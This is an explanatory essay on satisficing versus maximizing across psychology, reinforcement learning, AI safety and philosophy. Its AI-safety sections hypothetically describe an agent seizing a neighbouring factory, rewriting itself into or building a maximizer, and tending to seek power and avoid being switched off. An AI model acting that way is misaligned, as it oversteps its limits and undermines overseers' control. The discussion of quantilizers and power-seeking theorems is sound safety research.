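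The original questionnaire combines a goal (high standards), a means of reaching it (searching through alternatives) and a limitation (difficulty in deciding). In 2016 Nathan Cheek and Schwartz himself recommended measuring the goal of choosing the best separately from the strategy of searching widely. Otherwise, a high score could come from high standards, extensive searching or difficulty in deciding, and these would have different effects on happiness.

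The questionnaire also treats maximizing as a lasting trait, whereas the experiments show people changing how they search from one task to the next. Both can be true if people differ in their usual standards and adjust them to the situation. But a person's score would then poorly predict what she will do in a particular choice, especially when searching further is unusually easy or hard.

### Four people looking for a flat

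Ana might take the first flat that meets her standard for either of two reasons. She may care a great deal about where she lives, but have to take a day off work for each viewing. Or the flat may matter so little to her that even an easy viewing is not worth the trouble.

A numerical example shows how close the match can be. Suppose people view flats one at a time, and each flat's quality is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. Someone who has found a flat of quality 60 can expect the next one to improve on it by (100 − 60)²/200 = 8 points, counting no improvement as zero. She should stop if a viewing costs at least as much as 8 points are worth to her. A point is worth $50 to Ana and a viewing costs her $400, while a point is worth $2.50 to Ben and a viewing costs him $20. For both, a viewing costs the equivalent of 8 points, so both should take the first flat that reaches 60.

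Cleo also stops at 60, but she finds all flats above that level equally good and all flats below it useless. Dan values quality as much as Ana does and pays as little for a viewing as Ben. He should hold out for a flat of about 91, but he wrongly believes no flat is better than 67, so he stops at about 60 too. An observer who saw only which flats they took could not tell the four apart.

She could learn more by changing the situation. Suppose she pays them $15 towards each viewing, or asks what they would pay to exchange a flat of quality 60 for one of quality 90:

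| | Why they stop at 60 | New threshold with $15 off each viewing | Most they would pay for the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Viewings are expensive | 61 | $1,500 |
| Ben | Quality matters little | 80 | $75 |
| Cleo | Anything above 60 is equally good | 60 | $0 |
| Dan | He underestimates other flats | 63 | $1,500 |

The experiments on search and anchoring use the same approach when they change the difficulty of the sums or the price of a second. The approach works in our example because we assumed that each person calculates correctly from her wants and beliefs, and that the payment changes only the cost of a viewing. If Ben ignored the discount out of habit, he would keep his threshold at 60 and look like Cleo. Further tests might reveal the habit, but we would need more assumptions to interpret them.

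In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that more observations do not solve this problem. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behavior and includes all her limits and mistakes. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function, even if only by ignoring the reward. So even if we knew what Ana would do in every possible situation, we could attribute any goal to her, as long as we also attributed the right mistakes to her.

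Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest explanation is not enough either, because some absurd explanations are almost as simple as any explanation can be. We can start with a complete description of Ana's behavior and add that she is perfectly rational and wants only to behave that way. We can instead add that she is perfectly irrational, always does the worst thing by her own standards, and wants to behave in the opposite way. Or we can add that she wants nothing and acts as she does for no reason. Each addition is short, and any other explanation must also contain enough information to generate her behavior, so it cannot be much shorter than these. The sensible explanation, that she wants a good flat and cannot spare the days off work, may even be longer.

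We can still reject the absurd explanations, because we already know a good deal about what people want and how they go wrong. But the theorem means that this knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the behavior we are trying to explain. Caplin and colleagues assumed that students preferred more money to less, and Russek and colleagues assumed that chess players wanted to win. Given these reasonable assumptions, the studies can reveal a good deal about people's limits. When someone chooses a flat or a job, there is much less agreement about what to assume she wants. Asking her would help, but her answer is also behavior, and we would have to assume that she knows what she wants and reports it honestly.

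## Artificial agents with limited or satisficing designs

The designer of an artificial agent chooses its goal, whereas researchers who study people have to assume what their subjects want. She can also set how far ahead the agent plans and measure how well it serves her purpose. This lets her test whether a limited agent does best when its goal is the same as hers.

### A planner that cannot see far enough

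Reinforcement learning agents are programs that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can. Designers usually reward the agent for exactly what they want from it. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) separated the objective reward, which measures what the designer wants, from the internal reward, which the agent tries to maximize. Singh and Lewis later helped to develop computational rationality.

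In the first experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms in a three-by-three grid. The three rows are dead-end corridors that connect only at the left. There is always one worm, at the right-hand end of a corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The objective reward is 1 for each worm eaten and 0 otherwise. The next worm is always five or six moves away, so a perfect planner eats one about every 6.3 steps.

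The bird can see where the worm is, but it plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. If it plans three steps ahead and the worm is six steps away, every plan it considers earns no reward. It then picks a move at random and often goes straight back to where it came from.

Sorg and colleagues gave the bird an extra reward for doing things it had not done lately. If it last took an action in its current position c steps ago, repeating the action earns 1 − 1/c. An action from two steps ago earns 0.5, and one from ten steps ago earns 0.9. The full internal reward is

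internal reward = w₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + w₂ × (1 − 1/c).

Setting w₁ to 1 and w₂ to 0 gives the designer's objective reward. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, Sorg and colleagues searched for the weights that led the bird to eat the most worms. They compared the reward using those weights with the objective reward in 200 trials of 200,000 steps each.

The best internal reward did at least as well at every planning depth. At intermediate depths it did much better, and sometimes it helped as much as letting the bird plan two steps further. It made no difference at depth 0, where the bird does not plan and so moves at random whatever its reward, or at depth 8 or more, where the bird can always find a plan that reaches the worm.

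Giving a planner a reward that differs from the designer's objective can help only if the planner is limited. A planner without limits can find whatever behavior its reward ranks highest, so if its reward is the designer's objective, no other reward could lead to anything better. A limited planner with that reward may miss the behavior the designer would rank highest. A different reward can then steer it towards something the designer likes more than what it would otherwise have done.

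### Worse than moving at random

In the second experiment, the bird could plan ahead without limit, but it could see the worm only when standing on it and could not remember where it had already looked. The table converts the results to worms eaten in 200,000 steps.

| Agent | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 1,200 |
| Maximizes the designer's objective | 2 |
| Maximizes the best internal reward | 14,900 |
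| Remembers where it has looked and plans without limits | 23,100 |

The bird that tried to maximize the designer's objective ate almost nothing, probably because its model of the world predicted some chance of a worm every time it entered the nearest corridor, even if it had just found that corridor empty. Going back in was always the shortest route to a possible worm, so it kept going back. The recency reward stopped this by making the other corridors more attractive. In the best internal reward, recency had a weight of 0.989 and eating had a weight of 0.147.

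A third experiment included a dark room where the bird could not tell two positions apart. With the designer's objective as its reward, the bird repeatedly went in and out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. Sorg and colleagues added a penalty for entering places where the bird's predictions had been poor. The bird then took the longer route around the room and ate 0.0895 worms a step, compared with 0.0138 before and 0.0903 for the best agent that avoids the room. The same reward also worked well in another grid, where a fan blew the bird away from the worm. The bird ate 0.0782 worms a step there, compared with 0.0806 under a reward tuned for that grid and 0.0335 under the objective reward.

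These grids are tiny, and Sorg and colleagues built them to expose particular limits. They also tried a standard problem designed by others, in which an agent learns to swing up a two-jointed arm. An internal reward for the height of the arm's tip helped there too, except when the agent represented the arm's position most crudely. The experiments show that changing the reward can make up for a limit, though a programmer might have achieved similar results by writing an exploration rule into the planner.

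The designer also has to find the better reward. Sorg and colleagues simulated the bird with many different values for the weights, which is practical only when there are few weights and the simulations are fast. A second paper from the same year, *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010), presented a method that improves the reward in small steps while the agent is working. According to *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018), computing the best reward was still a big challenge. The right reward also depends on the agent's limit, so a designer who installs a faster planner may have to tune the reward again. A bird that can plan all the way to the worm, for example, no longer needs encouragement to wander.

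### How long a language model should reason

Language models that write out their reasoning before answering raise a similar design problem. Developers commonly train such models by rewarding correct final answers. If the reward depends on nothing else, training does not discourage further reasoning that might help only slightly. Developers can subtract a penalty for each token (a word or part of a word), but they must then choose the size of the penalty.

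Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and that longer reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer as follows:

| Length of reasoning | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.96 | 0.70 |

Suppose the developer values a correct answer at 1 and counts every thousand tokens as a loss of 0.02. Suppose also that training works perfectly, so the model learns to reason for the length that earns the most reward on each kind of question.

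| Penalty per 1,000 tokens in training | Tokens on easy questions | Tokens on hard questions | Average value to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.630 |
| 0.02 | 1,000 | 10,000 | **0.715** |
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.655 |

Without a penalty on tokens, the model uses 9,000 extra tokens on each easy question to gain one percentage point. With too large a penalty, it stops too early on hard questions. A fixed limit of 1,000 tokens per question would also score 0.655, so the developer gains by training the model to distinguish easy questions from hard ones.

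In this example, the best penalty equals what the tokens cost the developer, because the model responds perfectly to its reward. Real training is imperfect, so a model trained with that penalty might still reason for too long on easy questions. A larger penalty might then serve the developer better, just as a reward for novelty served the designer of the worm-eating bird.

### Likely enough or as likely as possible

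Designers can also limit what an agent tries to achieve. Some AI safety researchers worry that a powerful maximizer would take extreme measures for small gains, and hope that an agent designed to aim for a "good enough" result would not. But "good enough" can describe very different agents.

Suppose a factory robot has to deliver at least 100 bolts and can choose between three plans:

| Plan | Chance of delivering at least 100 bolts |
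|---|---|
| Run the machine once | 0.95 |
| Run it, count the bolts and replace any that are missing | 0.99 |
| Do all that and seize the factory next door as a reserve | 0.9999 |

If the robot accepts any plan with at least a 0.9 chance of success, all three plans are acceptable, and it may well stop at the first one it considers. If instead it maximizes the chance of delivering 100 bolts, it has to seize the factory next door. Its target is just as modest, but there is nearly always some way to make success slightly more likely. This second robot is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer whose utility is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the same two-valued payoff that Simon used for satisficing.

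The effect of a threshold also depends on what it applies to. A robot that accepts any plan with an expected output of at least 100 bolts would accept a one-in-a-million chance of making 100 million bolts and otherwise making none. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* describes agents that, in the simplest case, try to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target. With a target of 100 bolts, such an agent would reject a plan to make 100,000, because it treats overshooting as a failure too. But it could still toss a coin between making none and making 200, so it needs further rules to exclude reckless plans.

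### Becoming a maximizer

Stuart Armstrong argued in 2011 that a satisficer has no reason not to turn itself into a maximizer. Suppose an agent wants its expected utility to reach some threshold. A maximizer with the same utility function, abilities and information would do at least as well, unless others punished it for being a maximizer. So if any plan can reach the threshold, the agent can also reach it by rewriting its own program as a maximizer. If the agent is able to rewrite itself, doing so may be easier than working out a detailed plan.

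Armstrong's argument shows that a satisficer can accept becoming a maximizer, but usually not that it would prefer to. If the bolt robot has already found a plan with a 0.95 chance of success, its rule gives it no reason to look for another. A reader replied with a case in which the satisficer has to change. Suppose an agent needs an expected payoff of at least 50. A fair coin toss will give it either 40 or a choice between 50 now and 60 later. If it always takes the first acceptable offer, it will take the 50, so before the toss it can expect only 45. If it first rewrites its program to hold out for the best offer, it can expect 50, which is enough. A narrower change, such as a rule to wait in this one case, would also work.

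An agent that cannot rewrite its own program might instead build a maximizer. The bolt robot could start a second machine that makes as many bolts as possible. That would satisfy the robot's requirement, but the second machine would keep making bolts after the hundredth.

Part of the difficulty is that a threshold does not determine which acceptable plan the agent will choose. To predict what a satisficer will do, we also have to know how it chooses among the plans that meet the threshold. Armstrong returned to the subject in 2015 with "Satisficers' undefined behaviour", a post listed in *Satisficer*, an index on GreaterWrong, which mirrors the discussion forum LessWrong.

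### Choosing at random above a threshold

Earlier work by Turner and others had shown that, in certain environments, most reward functions make it best to stay alive and keep options open. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) asked whether this result depends on the agent maximizing reward, and analyzed satisficers that choose at random among all acceptable outcomes.

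The paper uses the video game Pac-Man as an example, in which the player moves through a maze, eating things and avoiding ghosts. Suppose the game can end in three ways: a ghost kills Pac-Man at once, he survives and reaches a cherry, or he survives and reaches an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, and death is the best outcome in two of them. The table shows how many of the six assignments make survival more likely than death.

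| Rule | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Choose at random among outcomes worth at least 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Every rule favors survival at least twice as often as death, because there are two ways to survive and only one to die. Turner and Tadepalli proved a general version. Suppose one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, and swapping the copies leaves the agent's overall options unchanged. Then, for any set of utilities, at least n times as many ways of assigning them to the outcomes favor the larger set as favor the smaller one. This holds for maximizers, satisficers that choose at random, and agents that seek the worst outcome. An agent that survives and gains resources can usually reach many more outcomes than one that is switched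 off, so a satisficing threshold alone does not remove the tendency to seek power.

The result comes mostly from counting outcomes. Averaged over the six assignments, all three rules in the table lead to death a third of the time, the same rate as picking an outcome at random. The theorem treats all six assignments alike, whereas designers choose a utility function for a purpose. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that they have not proved anyone will build an AI that seeks power over the world, and that their results would not be worrying if the agent's aims matched human interests.

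Their satisficer also differs from Simon's, which takes the first acceptable option it finds. Suppose Pac-Man always considers the ghost first and accepts anything worth at least 3. He then dies under four of the six assignments and survives under two, so the tendency is reversed. The theorem does not cover this rule because the choice depends on the search order as well as the utilities. A designer could benefit from this if the agent reliably considered ordinary, harmless plans first. Safety would then depend on the search order, and the threshold would only determine when the agent stops searching.

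### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, designed agents whose rule for choosing actions favors ordinary plans. She called them quantilizers and presented them at a workshop in 2016. A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes this as a formal version of satisficing, although "good enough" here means better than most of what a person would do, rather than above a fixed level.

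Suppose an action has probability 1 in 10,000 under the trusted distribution and would cause some harm that the utility function leaves out. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer picks from the top tenth. If the harmful action is in that tenth, its probability becomes

(1/10,000) ÷ 0.1 = 1/1,000.

A quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and samples from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution over them. If q is one tenth, it never picks an action outside the top tenth, and no action becomes more than ten times as likely as under the trusted distribution. In general, a set of harmful actions with probability p under the trusted distribution has probability at most p/q under the quantilizer, and the expected damage is at most 1/q times as large. These bounds hold even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is.

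The next table covers 10,000 equally likely plans with scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the highest-scoring plan is harmful.

| q | Average score | Chance of choosing the harmful plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (follow the trusted distribution) | 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.0001 (always take the top plan) | 100 | certain |

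Reducing q from 1 to 0.1 gains 45 points, and reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 gains only 4.5 more, but each reduction makes the harm ten times as likely.

No other rule with the same guarantee scores higher. Under the guarantee, no action may be more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. An agent scores as well as possible within that limit by raising the best action to its maximum probability, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which gives exactly the top fraction q.

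Quantilizers also partly answer Armstrong's objection. A quantilizer will rarely hand control to a maximizer if people rarely do, even though this may be an excellent way to reach a threshold. If the trusted distribution gives that action a probability of one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will choose it with a probability of at most one in 100,000. This protection weakens as it becomes normal to hand work to powerful optimizing programs. If people did so in one case out of 20, the bound would allow the quantilizer to do it half the time.

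### What the bound assumes

The guarantee is relative to the trusted distribution, so it is only as good as that distribution. *When to use quantilization* explains the assumption that a teacher may forget to include some possible failures in the reward but should not leave out mistakes she often makes. If people routinely cause a harm that the utility function ignores, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may cause it up to ten times as often. If a learned model of human behavior wrongly gives a dangerous act a probability of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, the bound on that act rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. Even a small bound may be too high if the harm is catastrophic.

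The bound also covers only a single choice, so the added risk can compound over a sequence of choices. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps in a row, and a person would take each with probability 1 in 100, so that its chance under the trusted distribution is one in a million. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately with q = 0.1 could take each with probability 1 in 10. The chance of disaster could then reach 1 in 1,000, a thousand times higher rather than ten. If the quantilizer chose all three steps as one plan, the original bound would apply, but it would have to compare far more plans.

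According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of choices in Markov decision processes. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the policy, so planning this way is not fundamentally harder than ordinary maximizing in the same setting. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers quantilizers only if every option is equally likely under the trusted distribution, which excludes the distributions Taylor had in mind because they make extreme actions rare.

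### Thresholds for language models

Best-of-K sampling, a common method for improving the output of language models, limits how much more likely a harmful answer can become, much as a quantilizer does. The model generates K answers to the same question, and a second program, called a reward model, scores them and keeps the best. If a harmful answer has probability 1 in 10,000 each time, the chance that it appears among ten answers is at most 1 in 1,000, so best-of-ten sampling cannot choose it more often than that, even if the reward model always gives it the highest score. The language model itself is the trusted distribution here, so the bound is reassuring only if the model seldom generates harmful answers.

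*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) uses thresholds more directly. Many methods for making answers both helpful and harmless combine separate reward scores into a weighted sum. The paper's method, SITAlign, instead maximizes one score while keeping the others above set levels. It works during text generation, without retraining the model. At each step, it estimates how well the finished answer would score after each of a few likely next tokens and adjusts those tokens' probabilities accordingly.

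The evidence for a threshold comes from a small test. A language model with seven billion parameters generated answers to questions from a safety dataset, and a reward model scored their harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4, a larger language model, then rated each answer as harmless or harmful. It rated more than 90% of the answers scoring −12 or higher as harmless. The paper infers that −12 is good enough and that a higher score is unnecessary. But GPT-4 rated up to a tenth of the answers that met this threshold as harmful, and whether that is acceptable depends on the harm they could cause.

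To see how the threshold works, suppose the model has two equally likely ways to continue:

| Continuation | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −20 |
| B | 6 | −4 |

SITAlign also penalizes the model for moving away from its original probabilities, using the same penalty as Ortega and Braun. If that penalty has a weight of 1 and there is no threshold, the model chooses A about 98% of the time. With a threshold of −12, it can choose A at most half the time, because that brings the average harmlessness down to exactly −12. SITAlign enforces this limit by giving each point of harmlessness a weight of 0.25. A then scores 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 5 and B scores 6 − 0.25 × 4 = 5, so the model chooses each half the time.

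The result therefore has the same form as a weighted sum, except that the threshold determines the weight. If the threshold were −20, the model would meet it without any adjustment, and harmlessness would get no weight. Setting a threshold can be easier for a user than choosing weights, because she only has to specify what is acceptable. But the threshold applies to the average, so half the answers in the example still score −20, far below it. Simon's job seeker would reject every job with too long a commute, however short the other commutes were.

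In tests on the same dataset, SITAlign beat a leading weighted-sum method on helpfulness by 22.3% while meeting the harmlessness threshold, measured by how often GPT-4 rated SITAlign's answers at least as good as the alternative. With a threshold on humor instead of harmlessness, the gain was about 10%. These gains are useful, but the paper also recommends using GPT-4's judgments to set the thresholds, so a mistake by GPT-4 about what is harmless could affect both the method and its evaluation.

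SITAlign satisfices only on its secondary goals. It keeps trying to increase helpfulness however high it gets, restrained only by the penalty for departing from the original model. A flawed helpfulness score could therefore still do damage if it rewarded answers that were bad in ways no threshold covered.

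## Whether settling for good enough can be rational in itself

Settling for less can serve some further purpose. A designer gives an agent a modest target because she hopes it will behave more safely, and Simon's house seller accepts a fair offer because she cannot tell whether a better one will come. The philosopher Michael Slote calls this the instrumental conception of satisficing in his 2004 chapter *Two Views of Satisficing*. He has also defended the bolder claim that someone can rationally take less than the best even when she knows which option is best and could have it without any sacrifice.

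Simon's version of satisficing is advice for agents who lack time or information, so it revises only how agents should pursue their ends. In 1959 he wrote that a firm with several satisfactory alternatives "will choose the best of those known to be available." The bolder claim is that settling for good enough can be rational even for an agent with enough time and information. If that is true, then either rationality does not require people to serve their ends as well as they can, or more of a good thing is not always worth wanting.

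### A modest wish

Slote (1985), in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, imagines a fairy-tale heroine who can have one wish. She could ask for enormous wealth, but she asks for enough money to keep her family comfortable for life. When the wish-granter asks whether she would like more, she keeps to her request. She is not afraid of causing offense or being corrupted by riches, and she agrees that more money would make her better off, but she doesn't feel that she needs it.

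Slote distinguishes this heroine from an ascetic, who deliberately leaves herself unsatisfied. She also differs from the followers of Epicurus, who recommended modest desires as a way to a more pleasant life overall. She wants more only up to a point. Slote allows that someone who asked for the most could be rational too.

His evidence is that we don't find such wishes foolish, and that fairy tales don't present them as foolish, though they usually show human folly readily. This is fairly weak evidence. Readers may approve of the heroine because they suspect that great wealth brings trouble, even though the example rules that out. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, makes a similar objection to another of Slote's examples, in which a house seller has a firm offer and could safely wait a few days for a higher one, but accepts immediately. In real housing markets, turning down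 a good offer is risky. Schmidtz argues that we cannot simply stipulate that this risk doesn't influence our sympathy for the seller.

### A reason to prefer less

In 1984, Philip Pettit replied to an earlier version of Slote's argument. He accepted that the moderate person has a reason for her choice, because what she chooses is good enough. But he argued that she has no reason to choose it over the better option, so her choice is irrational.

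Schmidtz illustrates the point with a seller who receives two offers at once, one for $200,000 and one for $210,000, and would like the extra money. Since both offers are satisfactory, being satisfactory cannot count in favor of the lower one, whereas the extra $10,000 does count in favor of the higher one.

Slote answers that people do not always need a reason to prefer what they choose. His example is Arthur Balfour, the British politician, who reportedly once spent twenty minutes trying to decide which of two staircases to take to a party. Balfour could rationally have taken either. But the two offers, unlike the staircases, are not equally good. Schmidtz adds that a rational person may do some things for no reason, such as grabbing one blouse instead of another when she is late for a train, but this does not make the choice of blouse itself rational.

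Slote's better answer is that the moderate person does have a reason to prefer less, because great wealth is much more than she needs. This is a difference between the options, so it meets Pettit's objection. To show that people treat exceeding their needs as a reason, Slote asks why many of us would take one free copy of the morning paper when we could take two. A second copy would make us no better or worse off, but we don't need it.

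A critic could accept the newspaper example and still hold that lack of need only breaks ties. Slote replies that this would be an unstable compromise, because if lack of need counts at all, he sees no reason why it should never outweigh a gain in well-being. But lack of need might have only a small weight. It could then justify turning down an afternoon snack, another of Slote's examples, but not a fortune that would greatly improve someone's life.

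Slote does not apply this reason everywhere. He says that a moderate seller with firm offers of $80,000 and $90,000 may well take the higher one, partly because he might need the extra $10,000 some day. But the moderate seller avoids holding out for more, which can look like "grubbing."

Pettit's objection therefore works against anyone whose only reason for choosing an option is that it is good enough, but not against someone who sees excess as a drawback. That person has a view about how much is worth having, not a new way of pursuing her ends, and a critic who disagrees has to argue about that view.

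A further objection is that Slote's heroine seems weak-willed, in the philosopher Donald Davidson's sense of intentionally doing one thing while believing that it would be better to do another. Slote answers that she thinks the outcome of her choice is less good for her, but does not think the choice itself is worse. By her own standards, she has done the best thing she could. His argument therefore challenges the idea that a rational person must seek the most well-being for herself. Expected utility theory does not require this, because utility in it measures what someone prefers, which need not be what benefits her.

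### Settling now for the sake of later

Schmidtz thinks Slote confuses moderation, which concerns how much someone wants, with satisficing, which concerns how she goes about getting it. Someone whose goal is to be a millionaire by thirty may stop as soon as she has a million, which makes her a satisficer with immoderate wants. Someone with modest wants may look for the best way to meet them.

On Schmidtz's account, people satisfice in one part of life so that their lives as a whole will go better. A house-hunter who spends more time on viewings has less time for children, friends and work. Schmidtz reports that the philosopher Jay Rosenberg listed the features he wanted in a house and decided to take the first one with at least 85% of them. The first house he saw scored 85%, so he bought it and had lived there ever since.

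Schmidtz thinks settling for good enough works best when we know what we want and care little about the difference between satisfactory and best, as with toothpaste. If we know more about the alternatives than about our own goals, it may be better to compare the alternatives and take the best. Either way, we are choosing how to spend limited time.

Slote also argues that people who always seek the best suffer anxieties that more casual people avoid. Schmidtz agrees, but points out that this counts only against seeking the best in every small matter. Someone who wants her whole life to go well has a reason to avoid that anxiety.

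Schmidtz explains moderate ambitions in a similar way. In *Beyond Optimizing* (1989), Slote described a woman who wants to be a really fine lawyer like her mother but does not want to be as good a lawyer as she can be. Schmidtz suggests several reasons for such an aim. It may leave her time for other things, or it may be a step towards a higher aim. It is also more concrete, since she can see how her mother works. He allows that she might also want moderation for its own sake, but then moderation is one of her ends.

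Schmidtz concludes that satisficing can have only instrumental value, because anyone who gives up a preferable outcome needs a reason. He exempts the aim of making life as a whole go as well as possible, because no other goal competes with it. That is true because he defines this aim to include all the others, but the definition cannot show that Slote's heroine is mistaken. If she cares about not having too much, her modest wish may be part of what makes her life go well by her own standards.

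### Does satisficing collapse into maximizing?

Satisficing might not be a separate kind of rationality if every good reason for settling turns out to be a reason for thinking that settling is best overall. The philosopher Michael Byron's *Satisficing and optimality* (1998) starts from the common view that practical reason is strictly instrumental, meaning that it finds suitable means to our ends. He points out that people who hold this view still have to specify how means should relate to ends. A maximizer requires the means that serve our ends best, while a satisficer accepts means that serve them well enough.

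The satisficer then faces a dilemma. If she passes over a better means to save time or money, or because she dislikes excess, she has found the best option once we count those concerns too. If she has no such concern, Pettit's objection applies. *We Are Optimizers* accepts the first description and concludes that satisficers are optimizers, defending an undemanding idea of optimizing on which a decision can be optimal overall without being perfect. This conclusion leaves Rosenberg's method of buying a house unchanged, so the disagreement is partly about what to call that method.

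Mark van Roojen looks for a way out of the dilemma in *The plausibility of satisficing and the role of good in ordinary thought*, another chapter in the 2004 collection. He argues that one can rationally satisfice without maximizing anything, but only if some reasons for action are not about maximizing value. Keeping a promise may be an example. If I ought to keep my promise even when breaking it would get two other people to keep theirs, my reason is not to maximize the number of promises kept. In the same way, someone might have a reason to stop at enough that is not a reason to minimize excess. This is a claim about what kinds of reasons there are, not just about means.

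Byron, who edited *Satisficing and Maximizing*, asks in its introduction whether the contributors are talking about the same thing, but does not try to settle the question. The doubt is reasonable, since Schmidtz uses "satisficing" for a rule about when to stop looking, while Slote also uses it for refusing something that is already on offer.

### When morality asks for less than the best

Some contributors to the collection were more interested in moral choices. James Dreier argues there that ethical satisficing makes sense and rational satisficing does not. A good reason to treat them differently is that moral demands compete with a person's other concerns. Someone who gives a tenth of her income to famine relief could do more good by giving half, but she also has her own life to lead, and most people would say she has done enough. If only her own good is at stake, and she has already counted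 everything she cares about, no concern is left to justify a worse choice.

Slote goes further and thinks that ordinary morality sometimes lets us do the lesser good even when the greater good would require no sacrifice. This is harder to accept. If a rescuer could pull two people from a fire as easily as one, few of us would say that saving one was enough. Slote can reply that saving one of two is not close enough to the best result, but then he has to say how close a result must be to count as good enough.

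Hurka (2004), in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, shows how much depends on whether the threshold for "good enough" is absolute or comparative. An absolute threshold requires people to improve a situation until it reaches a fixed level. A comparative threshold requires them to make some reasonable share of the largest improvement they could make. For example, if a village's well-being is measured from 0 to 100, an absolute threshold might be 60, while a comparative one might require half the possible improvement.

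| Village now | Best that the agent could achieve | Absolute threshold requires | Comparative threshold requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 50 | 35 |
| 70 | 90 | 70 (no action) | 80 |

The absolute threshold is more demanding for the poor village, where it requires as much as maximizing would, and the comparative one is more demanding for the prosperous village. To choose between them, we need to judge how urgent it is to help people who are badly off. This is a judgment about ends, and we cannot choose a threshold just by knowing which results are better.

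### A wine that is never ready

All these examples have a best option to compare with the others. In 1983 John Pollock described a case without one, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013). A bottle of EverBetter Wine improves forever, and its owner must decide when to drink it. In Schmidtz's version, the owner is immortal, and however long she has waited, she would be better off, all things considered, waiting one more day.

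Suppose that after n days the wine is worth 100 − 100/(n + 1), and that never drinking it is worth 0.

| Days waited | Value of drinking the wine | Gain from waiting one more day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 16.7 |
| 9 | 90 | 0.9 |
| 99 | 99 | 0.01 |
| 999 | 99.9 | 0.0001 |

No day is best, because the next day is always better. The value gets as close to 100 as we like but never reaches it. If the owner waits whenever waiting would be an improvement, she will wait forever and get 0. Each decision to wait looks right, but always waiting is worse than drinking the wine on any day in the table.

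A threshold avoids this. If the owner decides to drink the wine once it is worth 99, she will drink it after 99 days. Waiting longer would have improved the wine by less than one point. A threshold is a sensible substitute for maximizing here because it gets her close to a limit that she cannot reach.

A particular threshold is harder to justify if the wine's value has no limit. Suppose it is worth n points after n days. With a threshold of 99 she still drinks the wine, but a threshold of 999 would have given her 900 more points, and one of 9,999 another 9,000. Without an upper limit, no threshold can be close to the best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts unbounded value among the four major challenges to expected utility theory.

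Schmidtz suggests that the owner might limit herself to the current year and drink the wine on New Year's Eve. She could defend choosing some day, because the only alternative is to put off the decision forever, even though she could not defend that particular day over the next one. This is a good defense of picking a day, but it doesn't explain why she should prefer New Year's Eve to tomorrow, when the wine may be much worse.

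The example does refute one simple principle, that it is always irrational to take an option when you know of a better one with no added drawback. Otherwise the owner would be irrational whatever she did. But she still prefers better wine, and the threshold is only a means of getting some. The case also depends on her having no reason to hurry. In the version with a limit of 100, if each day's delay made the wine worth 2% less to her, she would do best to drink it after seven days.

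Slote's heroine may be in a similar position to the owner of the wine. If she can wish for any sum of money, there is no largest sum, so she has to settle for less than she could have named, which may be part of why her wish seems reasonable. A fairer test of the bolder claim would offer her only two sums, such as $1 million and $10 million. If she still chose $1 million, she could not justify the choice by saying that she had to stop somewhere.

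### Two descriptions of a moderate person

Suppose she does choose $1 million. By her own estimate, her well-being would be 60 with $1 million and 90 with $10 million. We can say either that she refuses to maximize, because she turns down 30 points of well-being, or that she maximizes something else.

| Sum | Her well-being | Utility that levels off at enough | Utility that counts excess as a drawback |
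|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| $1 million | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| $10 million | 90 | 60 | 55 |

A utility function that levels off makes her indifferent between the two larger sums. That would explain why she does not bother to ask for more, but not why she refuses it when someone offers. A function that represents a firm refusal has to fall once she has more than enough, as it does in the last column.

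Slote objects to redescriptions of this kind. A person who dies to save others may be satisfying his strongest preference, but it doesn't follow that he was seeking his own greatest good. Slote is right, and the same is true of the heroine. But she can maximize utility without pursuing her own good, so Slote can deny that she maximizes her well-being without contradicting an expected-utility theorist who says that she maximizes her utility.

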